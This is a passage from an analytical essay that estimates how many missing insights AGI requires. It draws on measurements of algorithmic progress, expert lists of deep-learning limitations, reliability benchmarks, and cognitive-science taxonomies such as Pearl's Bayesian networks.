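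The readers disagreed about the number of insights. Some thought Hanson had clearly won, and cited Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as the product of a hundred little improvements over GPT-3. Others thought the main difference was computing power and the engineering needed to use it. One of them predicted that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code that differed from GPT-3 by zero to two concrete insights. On this view, the first system to reach a new level is often full of clumsy fixes, most of which later engineers find they can leave out.

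Both descriptions could be accurate. A team may need a hundred fixes to get a large training run to finish, even if a single idea accounts for most of what the finished model can do. To choose between them, researchers have to remove the improvements and measure how much performance drops.

### Measuring the size of past ideas

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters, and recorded how prediction error fell as computing power rose. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the remaining error by about 19% for the transformer and about 14% for the LSTM.

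That gap compounds, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But a transformer without four of the later, smaller refinements improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, which suggests that those refinements give about the same proportional gain at any size.

These results, extended to the training runs of 2023 and combined with published estimates for mixture of experts, imply that better methods had made language models 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352. Because gains multiply, its share of the total is calculated from logarithms, which gives 72% (log 352 ÷ log 3,360 = 0.72). Adding the Chinchilla correction raises the share to 88%. In Hanson's terms, the total is a little under twelve doublings. The transformer provided about eight and a half, Chinchilla almost two, and everything else fewer than one and a half.

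The gains look heavily concentrated in a few large ideas, but only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they would expect from ten years of better hardware. At the still smaller scale where a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, including rough estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting up text brings the total gain to a factor of about 76, and the transformer's share is less than half. If the 2023 total includes the same rough estimates for data and text-splitting, the transformer's share is about 60%.

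The estimates for large scale are very uncertain. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The transformer and Chinchilla still account for most of the gain across that range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the work for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computing power, and the revised version extrapolates nearly as far. Researchers may also have tuned LSTMs less carefully than transformers, in which case part of the gap would reflect tuning effort rather than design.

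Mixture of experts may be a third large idea. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found 20 at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain rose with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would lower the transformer's share from 72% to about 63%, so progress would still be concentrated in a few large ideas.

These results also weaken an argument that progress comes from many small innovations. Earlier researchers had found that the computing power needed for a given performance fell fairly smoothly, halving about every eight months, as it would with a steady supply of small improvements. But one large idea can produce the same curve if computing power keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The models' efficiency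 seems to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers, because the series includes no new inventions.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that a single architectural idea could contribute more than all the small ones combined, but Hanson was also right that ideas needed much more hardware before they produced results.

### After the transformer

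The period studied matters as much as the scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, covered 2019 to 2025, when the transformer was already in general use. For each year, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy question sets. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

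The data improved in fairly unglamorous ways. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger crawl of the web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would help a model learn. This is close to the steady gains from more and better content that Hanson expected.

The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would give an improvement of about 44 times, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. They add that much of the value of better recipes lay in making very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't show.

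Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who expects a new approach to replace language models, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guessed that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, other than the transformer itself, added up to perhaps a factor of ten, or 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train the original in 2019. Byrnes suggested that the 600-fold saving could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, but it doesn't require any single idea to account for a large part of the saving.

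People inside the leading companies describe a wider range of sizes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds many improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes one of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times. A tenfold gain equals nearly 13 of the small ones multiplied together, so these rare discoveries could account for half of all progress even if only one improvement in fourteen were that large. Amodei guessed that all the improvements together came to about a fourfold gain per year. Byrnes thinks this estimate is far too high, and suspects that it double-counts some hardware improvements as improvements in methods. Amodei knows much more about what the companies have found, as Byrnes admits, but outsiders can't check those findings.

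Epoch AI's estimate, which includes data and the training that follows pretraining, is higher still, at around ten times a year, with a likely range from 2 to 50. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, ten times a year makes a factor of a million, about the same as Hanson's twenty doublings. Nobody can name twenty deep insights from those years. Epoch AI finds the figure hard to explain by changes in design, and thinks much of the improvement came from better data and a handful of ideas whose value grew with scale. One reason to be cautious about the estimate is that developers often train a model on the output of a stronger one, which can cut the new model's cost thirtyfold or more, but only because somebody has already paid for the stronger one.

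Based on this history, Byrnes thinks that researchers who settle on an approach get close to the best it can do fairly quickly, and that the large gains come from switching to a new one. This view doesn't fit neatly on either side of the old debate. If he is right, the small improvements made between switches are little help in estimating how many switches AGI still needs. He rightly calls the evidence weak, since it comes from one technology over less than a decade.

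None of these measurements can show the size of an idea that adds a new ability, and even for familiar abilities, past progress may not predict future progress well. Forethought suggests that each level of computing power may have its own set of useful ideas, which researchers can't recognise until they have machines large enough to test them. Some ideas that will matter at 10³² operations may have almost no effect at today's 10²⁷.

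## Counting from lists of unsolved problems

Past ideas suggest roughly how large the missing ones might be, but not how many there are. The most direct way to estimate the number is to start from a list of gaps and work out what closing each one would take.

Suppose a list has ten gaps, of which scaling will close five and ordinary engineering another two. That leaves three gaps that may each need a breakthrough. If two of them have the same cause, a single insight would close both, and the count falls to two. If the third is really two unrelated problems, the count goes back up to three. Most people who publish a list stop after naming the gaps, which is easier than working out how many breakthroughs they require.

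### Forty limitations

The most systematic list is Carla Zoe Cremer's. In 2019 and early 2020, she interviewed 25 experts about the limitations of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Fifteen of them worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest in psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. She set the target somewhat below AGI, at a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks.

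Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked, for instance, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. Cremer listed every limitation the interviewees named, 40 in total. They ranged from adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to fool a network, to conscious perception.

That total is less reliable than it looks. Cremer shortened and paraphrased the items but deliberately didn't sort them into categories, and kept each expert's own terms even where two items might be the same problem under different names. Cremer therefore merged very little, and more interviews could only have made the list longer. Cremer called the total a temporary best estimate and expected research to show whether the true number was larger or much smaller.

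The experts also disagreed about what the limitations meant. Optimists thought it plausible that researchers already had all the basic insights, and that scaling and incremental improvements would be enough to reach AGI. Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling would be infeasible or too inefficient. An optimist could therefore accept most of the 40 limitations and still count zero missing breakthroughs.

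To find out where the two sides parted, Cremer looked for issues that both cited in support of opposite views, and found five:

- **Abstraction:** whether neural networks form abstract concepts effectively.
- **Generalisation:** whether their record of handling new data is a reason for optimism.
- **Explanatory models:** whether deep learning can build compact models of cause and effect, and whether human-level AI needs them.
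- **Emergence of planning:** whether long-range planning will appear if a network trains in a complex enough environment.
- **Intervention:** whether an AI has to learn by acting on a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning allows it to.

An optimistic answer to any of these lowers the count. Developments since 2020 have mostly supported the optimists on planning, because AI agents trained by trial and reward now carry out long software jobs. Intervention is harder to judge. These agents learn by acting, but largely in environments such as code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result and which are much tidier than the real world the experts had in mind.

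### Shorter lists

Marcus had already given ten reasons in *Deep Learning* (2018) why deep learning alone wouldn't lead to AGI. In his view it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and struggled to infer what a text left unstated. He also said it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, couldn't tell causes from correlations, assumed a stable world, gave answers nobody could fully trust, and was hard to engineer with. At least two of these aren't really gaps, since people are opaque too, and the difficulty of engineering is a problem for developers that Marcus said followed from the other nine.

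The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer to an actual count in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which discussed four breakthroughs instead of listing limitations. An AI would need to understand language well enough to acquire common sense from it. It would need to learn cumulatively, building new concepts and theories on old ones as scientists do. It would need to discover useful high-level actions for itself, so that it could plan over long periods without working out every small movement. And it would need to manage its own mental activity by choosing what was worth thinking about.

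A more recent list, on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, has six items: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its author illustrates hierarchical planning with making a sandwich, which includes getting bread, which in turn includes walking to the kitchen. The author thinks language models have made no progress on any of the six and that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years.

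### Adding up Aguirre's percentages

Only one of these list-makers went on to estimate what each gap would take. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, named 15 capabilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024 were below human experts. For each, he estimated the chance that scaling would be enough, that developers would need to add other known techniques, or that they would need new ones. These are some of his estimates:

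| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Abstraction | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Self-awareness | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Models of the world | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Sentience | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The last column, added up over all 15 capabilities, gives the expected number of gaps that need a new technique. It comes to 2.65, or 1.8 without sentience, which Aguirre considers unnecessary for an AI that can advance AI development. (His row for reasoning adds up to 105%, so nobody should take the decimals seriously.)

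The chance that AGI needs nothing new depends on how closely the capabilities are linked, so it can't be calculated from the average of 1.8 alone. If the 14 capabilities other than sentience were independent, the chance that none needed a new technique would be 14%. But Aguirre says they aren't, since progress on one usually comes with progress on others. If they were as closely linked as his percentages allow, the chance would be 70%. In the other 30% of cases, an average of six capabilities would need a new technique (1.8 ÷ 0.3).

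The expected number of missing insights would be 0.3 if those six gaps all had the same solution and 1.8 if each needed its own insight, or possibly higher if some needed several. The table supports quite different counts because it doesn't show whether the gaps share solutions or how many insights each one needs. Aguirre concluded from it that AI was on track to exceed human ability with existing or known techniques. That is a fair reading of most rows, though it assumes the known techniques will work in combination. He also set a demanding target, defining full AGI as matching top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks.

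### How the older items have fared

Some of these lists are old enough to check. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to January 2023 and found that most systems completely lacked persistence between sessions, long-range planning, and continual learning. They expected many of their claims about AI's limitations to be out of date within a year or two. The table compares those three gaps and five others with the state of AI in late 2026.

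| Gap | Who listed it | State in late 2026 | What closed or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Marcus; Cremer's experts | Closed | Scaling up transformers |
| Everyday inference from text | Marcus | Mostly closed | Scaling up transformers |
| Persistence between sessions | Leech and colleagues | Mostly closed | Engineering, such as stored notes |
| Mathematical reasoning | Cremer's experts | Closed | Reasoning models |
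| Long-range planning | Russell; Leech and colleagues; EA Forum | Mostly closed for software work | Reasoning models and practice on long tasks |
| Learning from little data | Marcus; EA Forum | Partly open | Scaling, for new ideas explained in a prompt |
| Reliability | Marcus; EA Forum | Narrower | Larger and better-trained models |
| Continual learning | Cremer's experts; Leech and colleagues; EA Forum | Open | Notes and frequent retraining, as workarounds |

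Five of the eight gaps have closed or mostly closed. This took one fairly large insight, the move to reasoning models, plus a lot of scaling and engineering. A forecaster who had assumed one insight per gap would have expected five. But the gaps that closed first were probably the easier ones, so the remaining three may need more insights than the first five did.

The transformer was already public when Marcus wrote, but much of his evidence about sentence structure came from experiments on older networks. A count of missing insights based on his list would have included at least one that already existed but that nobody had yet scaled up enough to show what it could do.

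His examples of common sense show how hard it is to tell which gaps need a new idea. He asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and he thought they showed that AI needed entirely different sorts of tools. Language models now answer them easily. They are still neural networks trained with backpropagation, and they learned the answers from far more text than anyone used in 2018.

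AI's mathematical ability improved almost as fast. According to *Don't treat AI's skillset as static*, AI couldn't do arithmetic reliably in 2021 and now resolves century-old conjectures every week. Scaling helped, but the move to reasoning models seems to have mattered more, because a proof takes many steps and earlier models had little training in checking their own work.

Data efficiency has turned out to be at least two gaps. The first is learning from a definition. Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21, and pointed out that anyone who hears the definition can use the word at once. Deep learning had no mechanism for this. A language model can now do it in the middle of a conversation, but only after training on trillions of words, while children learn their first language from a tiny fraction of that. The EA Forum post is still right about this second,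 harder gap.

The same author is less convincing in saying that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning. An AI agent that spends a day on a software job has to divide it into smaller tasks, and divide those again. A defender of the list could reply that the sandwich task is harder, because the plan has to specify how to move a body around a cat. That distinction is reasonable, but it would make much of the remaining gap a problem in robotics.

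### Continual learning

Continual learning is probably the best candidate for a gap that needs a new idea. After training, developers normally freeze a model's adjustable numbers and answer questions with the fixed version. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* compares the result to a static database that can supply patterns much like those in its training data but can't adapt to a changing future. This understates what current models can do, since they can work out a good deal from the text in their input, but what they work out lasts only as long as that text stays in the input, unless someone saves it as a note.

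People who see this as a gap disagree about what would close it. Aguirre gave an 80% chance that known techniques would be enough for learning and memory. At an event reported by the software company Workday, Geoffrey Hinton named "fast weights" as one missing idea. These are connections that change quickly and so can store a lot of information about the recent past. He said the brain's connections do this, while a transformer's stay fixed as it reads. Hinton and a colleague had written about fast weights in the 1980s, so if he is right, researchers have had the missing idea for decades but still don't know how to use it at scale.

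Others expect to need a whole new design. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that no amount of learning from text within a conversation can reproduce continual learning, and quoted Steven Byrnes's belief that developers can't turn the later stages of language model training into real continual learning. The reader said they didn't know Byrnes's reasons. The disagreement matters less under an economic definition of AGI, because notes and frequent retraining may be enough to meet it.

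### Reliability

Reliability is a different kind of gap, because current AI can usually do the task but sometimes fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants to see whether a model that got one right would also get the others right.

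The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the drop is simple arithmetic rather than a sign of hidden weakness. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four questions right and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 89% of the time.

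Small error rates add up over long tasks. Aguirre calculated that each step of a 20-step task has to be about 97% reliable for the whole task to succeed even half the time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, shows the effect. Seven models tried about 100 tasks five times each. Of the 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. In the other 94%, the model got part of the way or succeeded only some of the time.

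Better reliability may not need a new insight. For each model, Kelly and colleagues compared the share of families in which it succeeded at least once with the share in which it succeeded every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. These models presumably have broadly similar designs, so size and training must account for much of the variation between them. The EA Forum author argues that each further step, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes exponentially more data and often proves intractable. That may be true of the last few steps, but people make mistakes too, and whether AGI needs that much reliability depends on the job.

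The two leading models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also failed on different tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. If one of two similar systems can do a task well, the other probably isn't failing because the whole field lacks an idea. Only a few tasks were too hard for every model. On the hardest, which involved adding a feature to a compiler, all seven scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

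### Six gaps with one cause

A list of gaps overstates the number of insights needed if several gaps have the same cause. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) tried to find such causes by mapping the limitations from Cremer's interviews. Each arrow on the map means that progress on one ability would allow progress on another.

Variable binding, the ability to keep a role separate from whatever fills it, is near the start of their map. Someone who understands the sentence "John promised Mary to leave" knows who is leaving, and would still know if the names were different. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that representations with this property underlie grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory would let an AI learn from changing data, learn continually, and revise old interpretations when new information arrives.

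Excluding flexible memory, which is an intermediate step, there are six gaps: grammar, mathematics, concept formation and three kinds of learning. A forecaster who assumed that each gap requires a separate insight would count six, but the count is one if the map is right and variable binding is the only hard part.

Progress since then suggests a number in between. AI has mastered grammar and a great deal of mathematics but still doesn't learn continually. So whatever closed the first two gaps wasn't enough to close the others, and the six gaps had at least two causes. The map can still be right, because an arrow means only that one ability helps with another, but grouping gaps by a shared cause gives only a minimum count. On the same map, the three kinds of learning all depend on flexible memory, so they might now need only one more insight between them. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows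 themselves as an illustration and called the result far from definitive.

Marcus had experimental evidence for a different shared cause. In 1997 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some not used in training, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a network output 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to output a 1 as the last digit and didn't learn to. Adding units or layers made no difference.

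From this he concluded that neural networks can fill in between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He thought this limitation explained four items on his list: networks' need for data, how easily they are fooled, their trouble with open-ended inference and their poor transfer to new situations. He may have been right about the cause, but developers have since reduced all four problems, largely by training on so much material that fewer questions fall outside it. So the problems can shrink a long way even if their common cause remains. Whether AGI requires solving that cause depends on how often it will meet something unlike anything in its training data.

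### One gap with three problems

A single item can also hide several problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less on visual perception than on text, perhaps because more reasoning can't recover a detail that a model never took in. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on the 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which cover visual tasks that ordinary people do easily, from reading text in pictures to tracking objects.

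"Seeing as well as people do" may be more than one gap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. In 53% of cases, the model had misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. In 41%, it had failed to infer something that the picture only implied. Faulty abstract reasoning explained 5%.

That breakdown doesn't separate out a third problem. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) pairs clear pictures of things that contradict common sense with neutral multiple-choice questions. The wrong options are what one would normally expect to see. A model that picks one may have good vision but give too much weight to what it has learned from language.

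These three problems could easily need different solutions. A model that misreads visible details may need a finer representation of the image, one that misses implications may need more experience of how people and objects behave, and one that relies on expectations may need training to rely on the image instead. So a gap listed as one item could require three insights, or none if more and better visual data would fix all three problems. Counting the kinds of failure therefore doesn't establish how many ideas are needed to prevent them.

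*Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that on visual tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for exactly the same reason. This makes a common cause more likely here than in software. The models may all lack the same idea, or their developers may have trained them on similar pictures. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the training data and seeing whether the errors go away.

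### Gaps that nobody has listed yet

All of these methods can count only the gaps that somebody has noticed. The software engineer Steve Newman attended an annual computer graphics conference in the 1980s and 1990s, and he remembers that the films gained some important component every year, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. He would marvel at how real a figure looked in flickering torchlight, then laugh a year later at how cartoonish its hair had been, once he had seen a new way to simulate moving hair. Newman thinks AI is similar, because each new model is so impressive that people can't see what it lacks until a better one arrives.

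His example from AI is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. Earlier versions of ChatGPT left users to choose between a model that answered at once and one that reasoned first. GPT-5 made the choice itself, and many people reported that it often chose badly. Nobody would have listed "knowing when to think hard" as a gap in a chatbot that couldn't think hard. Russell had come close in 2019 with his item on managing mental activity, but he was thinking about AI in general. Newman also noticed that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, Sam Altman said AGI would come when AI could learn continuously, a gap Newman had never heard him mention before.

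This is a good reason to treat any list as incomplete, but the problem seems limited. Five of the six items on the EA Forum's list had already come up in Marcus's article or Cremer's interviews. The sixth, learning from video, was in Marcus's article too, but as a promising line of research. So the largest gaps have been visible for years, although people who write lists tend to read earlier ones, which would make the lists more alike than if they had been written independently. The gaps that appear late may mostly be smaller ones, like the hair.

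Newman is also unsure whether closing the gaps will take distinct insights. In some of his large software projects, a clever reframing suddenly made a hard problem simple. In others, he ground away until there was nothing left to do, and could never say when he had overcome the difficulty. If AGI is the second kind of project, people may look back for the key insights and not find any.

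## Counting from the study of the human mind

Another way to count breakthroughs, besides listing what AI can't do, is to estimate how many discoveries it would take to understand the human mind, the one working example of general intelligence.

### About ten more insights

In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky estimated that AI was missing about ten insights. He took the insight in Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* as his unit, and judged how many more of that size AI needed by what the contributors to *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* seemed to understand already. He ruled out one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. Issa Rice's entry on Issawiki suggests Yudkowsky's exercise, counting from the encyclopedia and Pearl's work on causality, but gives no number.

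He didn't list the ten, and he admitted that the estimate was more a sense than a calculation. When he later said that one or two might be enough, he was answering a different question, about how many architectural insights would let one small project outrun the rest of the world.

He ruled out a thousand because of the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. He considered at least 90% of that junk, and the rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain. But Pearl's own explanation of his idea for the encyclopedia takes up roughly 10 kilobytes of text, so the remaining 75 megabytes would have room for thousands of ideas described at that length. The size of the genome therefore doesn't help decide between ten insights and several hundred.

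Hanson replied that content mattered more, and compared the brain to New York, whose roads and subways may be badly laid out. Few people would move to a better-designed city in the desert, because a city is made good by all the people in it doing specific things. If he was right, ten insights might be enough to design a mind, but that mind would still have almost no content.

The encyclopedia is also hard to count from. *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, edited by Wilson and Keil, collects 471 short articles from six fields, including philosophy, neuroscience and linguistics. In a review, John Nerbonne noted that the editors had not attempted an overview of cognitive science as a whole, which suggested "a fragmented view of the field". Computational linguistics and natural language processing, two names for much the same subject, had separate articles that made little reference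 to each other. Anyone who counts missing insights from the book has to merge overlapping articles that the editors left separate, and two careful readers could easily arrive at very different totals.

### What Pearl made clear

Pearl's insight is a good unit to count because one can say exactly what confusion it cleared up. Many early AI programs reasoned with if-then rules. If a program has one rule that an earthquake may set off a burglar alarm and another that a ringing alarm suggests a burglar, chaining them will lead it to treat an earthquake as evidence of a burglar. But when people hear an alarm and then learn there was an earthquake, they worry less about burglars, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Yudkowsky uses this example to introduce the subject in *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*.

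Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Bayesian Networks*, the entry Pearl wrote for the encyclopedia in 1997, gives an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. No arrow runs directly from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the variables in between.

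To use the network, a program needs only the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It multiplies these to get the probability of any combination:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

If each of the five variables has two possible values, a table of every combination needs 31 separate numbers, while the network needs 11. With 30 variables that have at most two direct causes each, the table needs more than a billion numbers and the network at most 120.

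The burglar problem then needs no separate solution. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* gives a similar example with a sprinkler. Someone who finds the grass wet should put the chance that the sprinkler was on at 43%, then lower it to 19% after learning that it rained.

Pearl also worked out the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season, and the sprinkler runs on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees it running should be 89% sure that it is the dry season (0.40 ÷ 0.45). Someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season, so the probability stays at 50%. To represent an action, Pearl deletes the arrows into the variable that the action sets (here, the arrow from the season to the sprinkler) and recalculates.

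Psychologists had been stuck on the related problem of describing, in terms a computer could follow, how a child gets from evidence to a theory. Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, recalls that most researchers explained causal reasoning either as knowledge of physical mechanisms or as simple association. Pearl's networks also let researchers reason backwards, from patterns in the data and the results of experiments to the arrows that must have produced them. In 1989 Gopnik suggested to the philosopher Clark Glymour that children might do something similar, and Glymour answered that such systems were meant to do what humans couldn't.

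They later tested the idea with a machine that lit up and played music when a child put certain objects on it. By 2004, Gopnik and colleagues had shown that preschoolers could work out which of two events caused the other, infer causes they couldn't see and design new tests. Hundreds of studies have since broadly supported these findings.

This is why Yudkowsky called these networks an archetypal deep insight in 2008. The idea is short, and it helps with prediction, diagnosis and planning in any subject.

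Yet even the model insight is hard to count as a single insight. Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks* traces such diagrams back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Pearl began work on them in the late 1970s to explain how people read, and Pearl (1985), also titled *Bayesian Networks*, presented them to cognitive scientists as a model of memory. Methods for discovering causes from data followed in the 1990s, when Glymour and two colleagues reached very similar mathematics. An interview on The Peterman Post covers Pearl's "eureka moment", but the finished theory has at least three parts: a compact way to store uncertain knowledge, a rule for actions and a way to discover causes. Counting each part as an insight would turn Yudkowsky's ten into thirty.

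### One ability worked through

For a single ability, such as learning what causes what, the exercise would start with what a child can do, subtract what Pearl explained, and look at what is left.

One remaining problem is search. A program can check any one network against the evidence, but as variables are added, there are soon too many networks to check them all. Five variables allow 29,281 possible networks, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Gopnik describes two promising answers. A learner can test a random sample of the possibilities, or it can run experiments that rule out many at once. Later studies found that children are often experimenting when they grab blocks, a habit that Gopnik once joked made them harder to work with than computers.

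The other problem is where the variables come from. Pearl's example begins with "season" and "wet" already defined, but a child has to work out such variables from light and sound. This ability therefore requires two missing insights, or three if sampling and experimenting prove to be separate ideas. A full estimate would repeat this count for every ability in the encyclopedia. The problem of finding variables would come up again under vision and language, but it should count only once.

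Language models got around both problems without a general solution to either. Text comes with its concepts already named, and the people who wrote it had usually done the searching. Pearl didn't expect this. In 1997 he wrote that causal reasoning was hard to implement in neural networks, whose strengths lay in simple visual and motor functions. *AI Can’t Reason Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) argued that machine-learning programs couldn't tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise. Pearl's *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* argued that purely statistical systems couldn't express some causal questions.

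Any leading language model can now answer the rooster question and explain the difference between seeing a sprinkler on and turning it on. Pearl's mathematics may still be right, because the text that models learn from includes the results of many experiments and so is much more than a record of what tends to happen together. A model that answers such questions correctly probably also contains something that functions as a causal network, though no engineer had to build it in.

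### Lists of what a mind can do

Cognitive scientists have also drawn up shorter lists for AI researchers. The best known is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They thought human-like AI would need an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models, the ability to build new concepts from old ones, and learning how to learn, along with some way of doing all this quickly. They left open whether engineers should build these in or a system could learn them.

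One of their examples was the video game *Frostbite*, which a DeepMind program practised for about 924 hours and human players for about two. The program still scored less than a tenth as much as the humans. Their complaint about how much experience AI needs has held up better than the rest of the list, because language models have since learned a good deal about physics, people and causes from text.

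Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned this kind of list into a score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

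| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A total of 57 doesn't mean researchers have found 57% of the insights. Speed accounts for 7 of the 43 missing points, and faster chips might be enough to gain many of those. Both models are also well behind the best systems of late 2026.

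Google DeepMind researchers published a different list the following year in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also includes two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The researchers propose comparing AI on each faculty with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They published profiles of hypothetical systems but no scores for real ones.

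Both lists have ten items, and Yudkowsky's estimate was also ten, but these figures don't support one another. Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition, which have no separate rows in Hendrycks's table. The table also has a row for speed, which Burnell and colleagues leave out because it depends partly on hardware.

### From parts to discoveries

Turning lists like these into a count of missing insights requires assuming that the mind has separable parts, that each part needs its own discovery, and that AI researchers have to make all of those discoveries again.

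There is decent evidence that the parts are separable. Some people with brain damage can't store new memories but keep most of their old knowledge, and GPT-5's scores are uneven in much the same way. But nobody knows how many parts there are. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory behind Hendrycks's list has one general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the 16 as physical or sensory. They also split long-term memory, which the original theory counts as one broad ability, into storage and retrieval. The count can therefore be one, 10, 16 or more than 80, depending on how the mind is divided.

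Until quite recently, it was reasonable to assume that each part needed its own discovery. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of ways to test AI, observed that the broad human abilities roughly matched the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, perception and language. Researchers in those subfields mostly used different methods. Language models broke that pattern by learning grammar, translation, general knowledge and some arithmetic all at once from predicting text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten scores rose, and the only widely known large insight from that period is the move to reasoning models. Developers also had to train on pictures and sound, but they already knew how to do that.

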